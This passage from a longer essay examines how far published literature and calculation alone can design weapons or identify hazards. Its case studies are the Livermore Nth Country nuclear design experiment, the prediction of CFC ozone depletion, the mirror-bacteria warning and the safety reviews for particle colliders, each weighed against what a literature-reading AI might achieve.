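An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of 2.5, would have overturned the ignition result at its weakest point. It would have cut the safety factor there from 1.6 to 0.64, which would mean a spreading fire. The worst-case assumptions made an error in that direction unlikely. A second, larger protection was that no bomb could heat enough air to the temperature at which the safety factor was so low.

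## The Nth Country Experiment: a weapon designed from open literature

Castle Bravo's designers had secret test data and years of practice, and they still misjudged their bomb. By contrast, between 1964 and 1967 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists who had never worked on weapons to design an atomic bomb from published sources. Their work is the closest thing on public record to a direct test of weapon design by theory alone.

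The "Nth country" was whichever state might get the bomb next. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Livermore wanted to know how much protection secrecy still gave. Most of the evidence comes from two secret reports that the US government later released with large parts blacked out. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes the rules and the work. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) records the briefings that followed. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that collects declassified documents, published the second report in January 2025.

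### Three physicists and a committee

David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the experiment in May 1964, and Robert Selden, a young Army officer, joined them in March 1965. All three had just finished doctorates in subjects far from weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, though he had seen a model of a chain reaction made of mousetraps and ping-pong balls. Selden tried to show off the little nuclear physics he knew at his interview, and thought it odd that the interviewer didn't mind how little it was.

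The laboratory planned for one year, but the work lasted nearly three. Most of it was part-time, so the total was about three person-years, almost half of which went on the final report and other paperwork.

The designers could use any unclassified source. They sent every technical question in writing to a committee of laboratory staff, because a reaction in conversation might have given them a hint. Under the rules, they assumed that any material could be made into any shape, which removed manufacture from the problem. The laboratory also left out the production of plutonium or enriched uranium, which needs large plants. Everybody already knew that the bomb was possible, so the experiment tested only design, one of the four steps from idea to weapon.

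By December 1965 the team had a complete early design. They expected the few remaining calculations to take a month or two, not realizing how much they were missing. The calculations took up much of 1966 and gave them a much deeper understanding of the physics. They later wrote that they would have handed in the earlier version if they had known how long the rest would take.

### Answers from a weapons laboratory

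Under the rules, the designers had a library and could also ask support groups of senior Livermore staff to carry out calculations and experiments. A real bomb programme would have had such people. The groups were supposed to use only information and techniques from the open literature.

The chronology that Frank prints outlines the requests. In May 1965 the designers proposed a test of one component, and in July an experiment on another. Later that year the support groups "tested hypothetically" a new version of the first component, and the designers adopted it with small changes. The whole bomb had a hypothetical test in April 1967. The laboratory's test group told the designers to assume that the device had been set off, and then gave them the results.

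These tests were apparently done on paper. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes anonymous weapon designers calculating what each test would have shown. The article also mentions "a few controlled explosions", but nothing in the released documents confirms them.

When the designers asked for a calculation, the staff returned the results but kept the computer programs. They also answered only the question put to them. In the briefings Frank compared the staff to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston, but not that he is driving the wrong way. Dobson and Selden recalled that much of the difficulty was in finding the right questions. Early on they held some back for fear of looking foolish. Later they skipped one request to save time, then spent longer convincing themselves that their own estimates were good enough.

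Hardly any of the questions and answers are public. They are in a separate report from October 1967, which the National Security Archive did not publish.

### How far the result counts as theory

By 1964 other physicists had already done much of the measuring and had published almost twenty years of data on explosives, shock waves, reactors and nuclear reactions. Frisch and Peierls had been wrong about the critical mass by a factor of nearly eighty, but Dobson and his colleagues could look it up. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), Dobson said that such information greatly reduced the number of preliminary experiments a designer would need. An AI with access to the same literature would also need fewer of them.

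A lone AI would not have the committee, however, and how much that matters depends on where the committee's answers came from. If the staff calculated them from published data, a capable AI could have done the same calculations, and the answers count as theory. But the laboratory had been testing real bombs for more than a decade, and its senior people would have found it hard to ignore what they had learned when judging whether a component would work. Even a brief reply could have saved the designers from a mistake that no published paper would have exposed.

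The invented design described earlier depends on five independent assumptions, each 80 per cent likely to be right, so it has a 33 per cent chance of working. If a support group checks two of the assumptions and the designer corrects any errors, only three remain in doubt, and the chance rises to 0.8³, or 51 per cent. Nobody without access to the secret archive can tell whether the Livermore answers helped that much or hardly at all.

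The designers also picked up a few hints from their surroundings. In the autumn of 1965 a secretary rushed around collecting seminar notices that had gone out before anyone had declassified them. The designers gathered from the commotion that the seminar's subject was important to the laboratory. But the rules also kept them from explaining and defending their ideas to experienced colleagues, which Frank considered a vital part of such work.

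So the experiment tested design by calculation rather than pure theory, since the designers used published measurements and an unknown amount of expert checking.

### Did the design work?

Dobson and Selden believed their design was credible without a test. Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, reviewed it and were more doubtful. The laboratory's calculations, made with programs the designers did not have, gave different values for two of their numbers. Eby and Germain concluded that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted", but censors removed most of their reasons.

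Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, argues that people should stop citing the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. He found no sign in the 1967 report that anyone except the designers expected the bomb to perform as planned. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union trusted their weapons because they had corrected their equations against thousands of test explosions. He guesses that the experiment's design would have yielded a few kilotons at most, if it had exploded at all. He thinks three physicists with more experience, and some knowledge of engineering and chemistry, might have done better.

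The best-known evidence for success is Dobson's recollection, in 2003, that Frank took the two designers aside after their last briefing and told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein calls this comparison fairly empty. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, so a yield of either 5 or 45 kilotons would fit the description. In Dobson's account, he and Selden learned the outcome only then, but the 1969 report shows that they had received the results of the hypothetical test in April 1967.

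The documents published in 2025 strengthen the case that the experiment succeeded. In the 1969 report, Frank states that it did. When it ended, the committee held a party to celebrate "N = 6" (China had become the fifth nuclear power in 1964) and baked a cake with the words "Welcome to the Club". A State Department official who announced one of the briefings wrote that the three physicists had achieved a workable design. So the designers were not the only ones who seemed to believe in the bomb. But everyone was relying on calculations, and the predicted yield is still secret.

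Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done it. He placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the laboratory had chosen them partly for their ability to do independent research. The need for able physicists might matter less for an AI, which could have wider knowledge than any three people. But more knowledge of published physics would not replace the test explosions.

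### A credible design and a working device

A credible design is a set of drawings and calculations that competent judges expect to work, but only a test can show that the device does work. Livermore, founded in 1952, had learned this from its own failures. Its designers could read everything that Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two bombs fizzled, and one didn't even bring down the tower it stood on.

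In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, Dennis uses this story to show that tacit knowledge matters. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and can't fully put into words. His example is weakened by the fact that the new laboratory was deliberately trying unfamiliar materials and techniques, with which experienced designers might also have failed.

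His other figures are more persuasive. It took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapon designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people at that level. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American nuclear tests checked the computer programs rather than a particular weapon. Designers were often pleased if a result came within 25 per cent of the prediction. So the programs that Eby and Germain used to criticise the Nth Country design already relied on results from earlier explosions.

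Dennis expects missing skills to make a determined state's programme slower and more expensive, with more failures at the start, but he does not claim that they will stop it. Even with detailed documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet Union took four years to build an industry and rediscover the Americans' methods. Each extra failure gives outsiders another chance to notice a secret project. The Livermore report's modest estimate for its imaginary country still included a weapons plant with about 400 staff, besides the reactor and the factories that supplied it.

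An AI could produce a credible design in this sense without any of those people or buildings. But it could not rule out model error, so it could not be sure that a device built to the design would work.

### Knowing that it can be done

In 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, testified that the "big secret" was that the bomb had gone off. He said the world's physicists learned more from that fact than they could have from anything else. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, quotes him to explain what the Livermore designers knew before they began. The designers acknowledged this advantage when they compared their work with that of wartime Los Alamos.

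The knowledge even helped them search the library. Selden described looking under plutonium, uranium, high explosives and nuclear physics, and following the trail from there. Someone looking for a hidden hazard has no such list of subjects. The relevant facts might be in journals on glass or soil chemistry, under headings that nobody connects with danger.

Because bombs had already exploded, the physicists could also be sure they had made a mistake if their calculations showed that no explosion was possible. Katharine Way had no such evidence in 1938, so when a calculation went wrong, she blamed her model and missed fission.

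To illustrate the size of the difference with invented figures, suppose a designer has an even chance of finding a workable way to cause an effect that is known to be real. If the effect has only a 1 in 100 chance of being real, the chance of success falls to 1 in 200. After one failure, a designer who knows the effect is real should try again, but one who began with the 1 in 100 estimate should lower it to about 1 in 200, and might well give up on an idea that was right.

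The Livermore designers knew that hydrogen bombs worked, because several countries had tested them by 1966, but they still saw no way to design a credible one without testing. They added that they might change their minds after more study, because they had been in much the same position with the fission bomb early in the experiment.

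## Ozone loss and mirror bacteria: hazards first identified on paper

The Livermore physicists knew before they started that atomic bombs worked. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, had no such confirmation when they concluded in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would gradually destroy the ozone layer. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. Fifty years later, a group of scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Both groups worked mainly from results that other people had published for other purposes. An AI that could read published research but not run experiments would have to do the same.

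### From the spray can to the stratosphere

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. The ozone layer in the stratosphere, mostly between 15 and 35 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage living things. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases made of carbon, fluorine and chlorine. Manufacturers liked them because they are not very poisonous, do not burn and react with almost nothing.

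In 1971 and 1972 the British scientist James Lovelock sailed to Antarctica with a sensitive detector he had invented and found one of these gases in the air all along the route. He thought the gas might be useful for tracing winds, and wrote in 1973 that it posed no conceivable hazard. Rowland heard about the measurements at a conference and wondered what eventually happened to the gas. Molina joined him in the autumn of 1973, and they submitted their answer to *Nature* in January 1974.

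The amount of CFCs in the air roughly matched everything industry had ever produced, so nothing near the ground was removing much of them. Molina and Rowland considered what might remove them. CFCs hardly dissolve in water, so rain doesn't wash them out. Sunlight near the ground passes through them, and the hydroxyl radical, a reactive fragment that breaks down many other gases, doesn't react with them. They can therefore drift above about 20 kilometres, where they reach ultraviolet light strong enough to break off a chlorine atom. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere and that, if production stayed constant, the amount in the air would grow to between 10 and 30 times its level at the time.

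The loose chlorine atom then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Two reactions involving a chlorine atom turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can repeat the process, which chemists call a catalytic cycle.

How much ozone one chlorine atom destroys depends on how long it stays free. Methane can react with it to form hydrogen chloride. Laboratory measurements showed that chlorine reacts about a thousand times more readily with ozone than with methane, and parts of the stratosphere contain about ten times as much ozone as methane. On these figures, a chlorine atom would react with ozone about 10,000 times before it reacted with methane. Other reactions undo some of this ozone loss, but hydroxyl can also free the chlorine from hydrogen chloride, allowing it to destroy more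 ozone.

Molina and Rowland still had to show that there would be enough chlorine to matter. In 1972 the world produced about 0.3 million tonnes of one CFC and 0.5 million tonnes of another. In the long run, the stratosphere must destroy each gas as fast as factories produce it. For the first gas, 137 grams contain 6 × 10²³ molecules, so the rate for each square centimetre of the Earth's surface is

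(3 × 10¹¹ / 137) × (6 × 10²³) / (3.2 × 10⁷ × 5.1 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 8 million molecules per second

where 3 × 10¹¹ is a year's production in grams, 3.2 × 10⁷ is the number of seconds in a year, and 5.1 × 10¹⁸ is the Earth's area in square centimetres. The second gas adds about 15 million. Each molecule releases two or three chlorine atoms, which makes about 50 million chlorine atoms per second.

Other scientists had recently studied a similar cycle driven by nitrogen oxides from high-flying aircraft. They estimated that 50 million molecules of nitric oxide per second over the same area would remove 6 per cent of the ozone. Chlorine monoxide (ClO) reacts with oxygen atoms six times as fast as the corresponding nitrogen compound does, so chlorine looked at least as dangerous.

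Nearly all the inputs were already in print:

- Lovelock's and others' measurements of CFCs in the air
- industrial production figures
- laboratory rates for the reactions of chlorine with ozone, methane and other gases
- estimates of sunlight at high altitude and of how quickly air mixes upwards

Molina and Rowland made one new measurement, a routine lab test of how strongly the two gases absorb a narrow band of ultraviolet light. A rougher value would probably have led them to the same conclusion. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had independently found the chlorine cycle, but they were considering rocket exhaust, not CFCs, as the source of chlorine. The hazard followed from published results, but nobody had worked it out, and an AI with the same journals could plausibly have done so.

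### A forecast of a few per cent

Committees of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued at about the same rate. Molina and Rowland had not estimated this in their first paper. The committees' central estimate was about 7 per cent in 1976 and 16.5 per cent in 1979. It then fell to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982, and to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. The estimates changed so much partly because chemists kept remeasuring reaction rates and adding reactions to their models, such as the one in which chlorine monoxide combines with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, which stores the chlorine in a harmless form.

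In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published ozone measurements from Halley Bay, a research station on the Antarctic coast. Ozone is measured in Dobson units, and 100 units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. The October average had fallen from about 300 units in the 1960s to about 200 by 1984. The models had predicted hardly any measurable loss by then.

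The forecasts were worldwide averages, so they can't be compared directly with the Halley Bay figure, which was for one place in one month. By the early 1990s the worldwide average had fallen by about 5 per cent, partly because of a volcanic eruption, so the global forecasts had been about the right size. But the models did not predict the hole over Antarctica, where nearly all the ozone between altitudes of about 14 and 20 kilometres disappeared in the spring of some later years.

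### What the clouds did

The models treated the stratosphere as a mixture of gases. In the dark Antarctic winter, however, the air gets cold enough for thin clouds to form, and two stores of harmless chlorine react on the surfaces of the cloud particles:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate hardly react with each other as gases, but they react quickly on the particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine gas into atoms.

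That still leaves a puzzle, because Molina and Rowland's cycle needs free oxygen atoms, and these are scarce at the height of the hole. Luisa and Mario Molina found a cycle that doesn't need them:

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

The first step requires two molecules of chlorine monoxide to meet, so its rate is proportional to the square of the concentration. A hundredfold rise in concentration makes the reaction ten thousand times faster. An omission that looked modest could therefore cause the models to miss an enormous local effect.

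In their 1974 paper, Molina and Rowland said that almost nothing was known about how chlorine might react with particles in the stratosphere. They had identified this source of error in the model more than ten years before anyone saw the ozone hole. During those years, better measurements of the gas reactions refined the forecasts, but the forecasts still left out the reactions on particles. The forecast of ozone loss was lowest in 1984, when the hole had already been growing for several years.

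By 1984, satellites had mapped the polar clouds, and chemists knew about both stores of chlorine. A careful reader of the published record might well have asked what happened when the two stores met on the clouds. But nobody had properly measured how fast they react on ice, so the reader could not have predicted whether the ozone loss would be trivial or nearly total.

Someone with access to the raw data could have discovered the ozone loss without predicting it first. A NASA satellite had been recording low ozone over Antarctica for years. The processing software marked readings below 180 units as suspect, and NASA scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared. An AI that went through those files without assuming that odd values were errors could have found the hole earlier, and nobody outside would have noticed.

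### Flying into the hole

By 1986, researchers had proposed three kinds of explanation for the ozone hole. Susan Solomon, Rowland and others blamed chlorine reactions on cloud particles. Some researchers thought that changing winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, and others suspected nitrogen compounds produced by a peak in solar activity. All three could account for the fall in ozone at Halley Bay, but they predicted different amounts of other gases.

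In 1986, Solomon led an expedition to McMurdo Station in Antarctica that found unusually high levels of a chlorine compound and very little nitrogen dioxide. The chlorine theory had predicted this, while the solar theory had predicted the opposite. About 150 people took part in a larger campaign based in Punta Arenas, Chile, in August and September 1987. Instruments on a converted spy plane measured roughly a hundred times the usual amount of chlorine monoxide in the polar air at about 18 kilometres. By mid-September, ozone fell sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose. Laboratory experiments the same year showed that the reaction on ice was fast.

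Governments acted before these results were available. They agreed in September 1987 on a protocol to control CFC emissions, as Rowland's *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987) recounts. In 2009 a NASA team simulated a world without such controls, in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. Two-thirds of the simulated world's ozone was gone by 2065.

Two chemists identified the ozone hazard in a few months, mostly at their desks, but determining its size required satellites, decades of records from a polar station, and aircraft that everyone in Punta Arenas could see. Nobody had to create the hazard to study it, because industry had been releasing the gases for decades.

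### Left-handed and right-handed life

Many molecules of life are chiral, or "handed", meaning that, like a hand, they cannot be turned to match their mirror image. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, while their sugars, including those in DNA, are right-handed. Handedness matters because whether two molecules bind often depends on their shapes.

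A mirror bacterium would be an organism made entirely of mirror-image molecules. None is known to exist, and evolution could not produce one from ordinary life, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once. But Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue in the *Science* article *Confronting risks of mirror life* that scientists might one day be able to make one and should not. The 38 authors include immunologists, ecologists and several people who had once wanted to create such an organism. According to Asimov Press's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, some of them shared a $3 million grant in 2019 to work towards mirror cells.

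Their argument starts with infection. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and in healthy people the immune system kills them. It detects them mainly through receptors that fit particular bacterial molecules. The reversed molecules of a mirror bacterium would probably not fit, so the immune system might not respond. Immune cells also normally cut a foreign protein into pieces and display them to other cells, but in experiments mirror proteins resisted the cutting and did not reliably cause the body to make antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply inside hosts of many species without any special adaptation to them.

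The same mismatch could protect a mirror bacterium outdoors. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest it. Adamala and colleagues compare it to an invasive species with few natural enemies. In their most worrying scenario, it spreads through many ecosystems and causes lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

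David Relman, one of the authors, cites medical evidence from people born with faulty immune receptors. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports that children with some of these conditions die young even with antibiotics and other treatment. Relman thinks everyone would have several such deficiencies at once against a mirror bacterium. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because those children die from ordinary bacteria that are well adapted to living in humans.

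The basic idea was at least 32 years old in 2024. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop (Smith 2025), James Smith, another co-author, quoted a 1992 letter in *Science* that described the hazard in a few sentences and said mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life. According to WHO, nobody assessed the hazard thoroughly until building mirror life began to look possible. Most of the relevant immunology and ecology was already available, so inattention caused much of the delay, and an AI that systematically looked for dangers might not be inattentive in the same way.

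### How sure the authors were

Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain". They give no probability and say only that they cannot rule out their worst scenario. Most were sceptical at first but became deeply concerned that widespread harm was plausible. Asimov Press notes that their accompanying roughly 300-page report relies heavily on words such as "may" and "possible".

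They thought the ability to make a mirror organism was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. In January 2025 the British government's chief scientific adviser held a meeting of experts, some of whom had co-written the *Science* article. The meeting notes, *Mirror life* (Government Office for Science, 2025), record some consensus that mirror organisms were "at least decades away", although a breakthrough could shorten the wait. AI-assisted advances in biology could also shorten it.

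The British notes also point out that reversed molecules, which might help a bacterium escape the immune system, might prevent it from harming its host in the ways that ordinary bacteria do. The argument depends on how these two effects would balance, which nobody has measured. It is also unclear how well a mirror bacterium could feed itself. Many nutrients in a body would have the wrong handedness for it, but some have no handedness, and even slow growth could be harmful.

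The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition could do without some measurements because the reaction died out in their calculations even when they exaggerated every danger. The same approach can't rule out a disaster from mirror bacteria. Depending on which plausible values are chosen for the bacterium's uncertain properties, the result ranges from a global catastrophe to a bacterium that starves or does little damage. A longer calculation with the same inputs would leave both outcomes possible.

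### What critics and reviewers have said

Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, is the best-known critic. Zhu (2025) wrote in *Nature* that creating a mirror organism "lies well beyond the reach of present-day science", because researchers cannot yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. He compares early restrictions on research to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He suggests that governments wait until somebody builds an ordinary cell from parts, and he thinks they would still have enough time to regulate mirror cells.

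This argument is mainly about timing. Zhu accepts that some mirror organisms could be harmful and says that banning the creation of dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial. He also has an interest in keeping his field free of new restrictions, although Adamala and colleagues do not want them for most research with mirror molecules either.

Zhu's biological objection bears more directly on whether the hazard is real. Bacteria carry complex sugars whose handedness is less uniform than that of proteins or DNA. Citing a letter by Derda and colleagues, he suggests that a whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins or DNA do. If so, the experiments with separate molecules would make the danger look greater than it is.

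Some evidence suggests that the immune system can respond to reversed molecules. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* notes that certain natural bacteria have an outer coat of right-handed amino acids, and that a vaccine based on one such coat produced antibodies. Mammals are therefore "not completely defenseless", but the response lacks the helper cells that normally strengthen it, and relying on it would probably not be ideal. *Microbial Primer* adds that some antimicrobial molecules do not depend on handedness and might still work, but it is unclear what would prompt the body to produce them if its receptors missed the infection.

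At an immunology meeting in April 2026, Wang described early work in which mice made antibodies against mirror peptides (short chains of amino acids) that had been attached to other material to help the immune system detect them (*Beyond the immune system countermeasures for mirror life*, 2026). Nobody has shown that such antibodies would protect an animal. The panel also said it is unknown whether the body's first-line receptors recognise mirror molecules at all.

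Official bodies have mostly taken the warning seriously. WHO says mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. But WHO relies heavily on the 2024 analysis and repeats its estimate that mirror life is at least a decade away, so its agreement is not an independent assessment.

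The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a wider range of opinion. It summarises a two-day workshop held in Washington in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which several of the *Science* authors advise. One participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Others disagreed about how the immune system would respond, whether mirror organisms could survive outdoors and whether predators would eat them. The proceedings report no consensus, and some participants wanted more research to reduce the experts' disagreements.

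### The experiment nobody should do

Some of that research can be done safely. Adamala and colleagues recommend studying how immune systems react to separate mirror molecules, as long as nobody makes a mirror bacterium or its key precursors. Scientists could also look for mirror microbes in nature. The current consensus is that none exist, but this is not certain. Zhu raises the possibility that they have always existed, and if people had been living alongside them without harm, the worst scenario would be much less likely.

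These studies could considerably change the estimated odds, but none of them would show how a complete organism behaves in a body or a forest. The British experts concluded that many of the risks will remain unknown unless someone creates mirror life. A mirror bacterium in a sealed laboratory would answer some questions, but Adamala and colleagues oppose making one, even with built-in safeguards, because accidents happen in the most secure laboratories and somebody could later misuse the organism or the method.

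Aircraft measurements could test Molina and Rowland's theory without making the ozone hole any worse, but the mirror-life warning has no equivalent test. An AI could have assembled much of the 2024 analysis from published papers without leaving a visible trace, and it would have reached the same uncertain conclusion. To find out more, someone would have to try to build a mirror bacterium, which Adamala and colleagues describe as a far more complex feat of biological engineering than anyone has achieved. They want governments to consider monitoring purchases of certain mirror-image ingredients, so that such an attempt would be harder to hide.

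## Particle colliders: what can be said about unknown physics

Physicists have built two machines that some people feared would destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, mostly collides protons, at much higher energies. Both machines were meant to explore conditions that existing theory might not fully describe, so safety reviewers had to consider undiscovered physical laws.

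The public worry began with a 1999 letter to *Scientific American* about black holes at RHIC. According to *The Black Hole Case*, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that black holes were not credible, but added that the collider might produce strangelets, small lumps of the strange matter in Bostrom's example. He thought a strangelet disaster was "not plausible". Brookhaven's director then asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the dangers. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 1999), covers vacuum decay, black holes and strangelets.

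### The three feared outcomes

Physicists regard empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, roughly as water can be liquid or ice. If its present state is not the one with the lowest energy, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of a lower-energy state. The bubble would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Theory suggests that creating one would take a much greater concentration of energy than RHIC could provide. But Jaffe and colleagues admitted that theory alone could not give a compelling limit on the risk, because physicists knew too little about the forces that act at higher energies.

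For black holes they had a simple calculation. Squeezing a mass M into a region of size R makes a black hole when the ratio

k = 2GM / (Rc²)

reaches about 1, where G is the constant of gravity and c is the speed of light. Jaffe and colleagues took M to be about ten thousand proton masses and R to be 10⁻¹⁵ centimetres, both generous values, and got 10⁻²². Those inputs actually give about 3 × 10⁻³³, so they seem to have made a slip that overstated the ratio tens of billions of times. RHIC was even further from making a black hole than they thought.

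The calculation assumes that Einstein's theory of gravity holds at very short distances. Some theorists have proposed that space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, which would make gravity far stronger at those distances. If they are right, the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory undermined Wilczek's reasons for ruling them out.

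CERN's first safety review, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), relied instead on the argument that a microscopic black hole should vanish almost at once. Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and shrink. Most physicists accept that this radiation exists, but no experiment has been sensitive enough to detect it, and a few theorists have suggested that it may not always occur. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticizes physicists for replacing one safety argument with another as theory changed, though it does not conclude that the LHC is dangerous.

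A more general argument from quantum mechanics also suggests that the black holes would vanish. An object decays unless a conservation law prevents it, so if two quarks can merge into a black hole, the hole can turn back into ordinary particles. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, estimate that this would take about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. They then examine what would happen if the argument were wrong.

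The strangelet problem is different because it concerns an uncomputed consequence of a law physicists already know. Protons and neutrons contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain many of a third kind, the strange quark. The theory of the forces between quarks, quantum chromodynamics, is well established, but nobody can calculate from it whether strange matter is stable. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, say that the calculation would require major theoretical breakthroughs.

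Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions for a disaster:

- Strange matter is stable in large amounts.
- Very small lumps last long enough to be dangerous.
- The stable form has a negative electric charge.
- A collision can produce such a lump.

A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus. That would make the strangelet positive, but it would then capture electrons, become negative again and absorb another nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no absolute barrier that would stop it from growing. A positive strangelet would be harmless, because it would repel nuclei.

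They thought the last condition was one of the least likely to hold. In earlier experiments, each additional proton or neutron in a cluster made the cluster about 50 times rarer, and they estimated that each strange quark would make it another 5 times rarer. A cluster of two forms about once per collision. A dangerous strangelet with the mass of 20 protons would need 18 more particles and 22 strange quarks, so its chance of forming in one collision is about

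0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

RHIC's planned 200 billion collisions would raise this to 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The estimate extends a rule measured on small clusters to much larger ones, and one proposed way of making strangelets did not follow the rule. By 2008, RHIC's data had provided strong evidence against that proposal. The collisions behaved like a heat source at 1.6 trillion degrees, and a strangelet would be very unlikely to form at that temperature.

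### What cosmic rays have already tested

All three arguments depend on theories that might be wrong or incomplete, so the reviewers wanted evidence that did not depend on those theories. They found it in cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years. If a particle collision can cause a disaster, these collisions should have caused one already.

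The comparison takes several steps. The LHC was designed to bring two protons together with a combined energy of 14,000 GeV (billion electronvolts). A cosmic ray hits a proton that is nearly at rest, which is less effective, so it needs far more energy to match this. The required energy is the square of the collision energy divided by twice the proton's rest energy:

14,000² / (2 × 0.94) ≈ 10⁸ GeV

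Detectors show that about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays of at least this energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth has an area of about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The total so far is therefore

(5 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (5 × 10¹⁸) × (1.4 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

Ellis and colleagues expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors over their lifetimes. Cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of more than a hundred thousand LHC programmes on the Earth. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so the equivalent there is about a billion programmes.

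This argument works best for the vacuum. A bubble of new vacuum would expand wherever in the universe it began and however fast the particles that started it were moving. Cosmic rays have produced about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at or above RHIC's energy in the observable universe. CERN's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, in which the laboratory's scientific policy committee assessed the 2008 review, concludes that no future accelerator could endanger the vacuum either, because cosmic rays also collide head-on at far higher energies than people will ever reach.

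### Fast products and slow ones

Black holes and strangelets are harder to rule out, because the danger depends on how fast they move. A head-on collision between two protons in a collider can produce one that is almost at rest and might stay in the Earth. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary proton, the product keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. So the Earth might have survived cosmic rays only because any dangerous objects they produced flew through it.

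An electrically charged black hole would stop, because its charge would drag on the surrounding matter. The worrying case is a stable, neutral black hole. Most black holes would start with a charge, and the process that removes it depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. A black hole that started with a charge could become neutral and stay stable only if that process worked while Hawking radiation failed. Shared assumptions usually weaken a set of safety arguments, but here they help, because closely related processes are less likely to fail separately.

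Giddings and Mangano nevertheless supposed that this happened. They studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. Their result depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger, extra-dimensional form to the familiar one. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two arguments applies at every possible distance. They also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars, much as the physicists of 1946 exaggerated the danger of igniting the atmosphere.

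To assess the risk from strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues looked at the Moon, which has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Cosmic rays include iron nuclei, and about 10²⁸ iron-on-iron collisions have occurred there at energies that earlier accelerators had reached. But a fast strangelet would probably break up in the soil before it stopped. They allowed for this with one fairly pessimistic assumption about strangelet speeds and obtained the following limits on the chance of a disaster over RHIC's lifetime, where "gold" stands for all very heavy nuclei.

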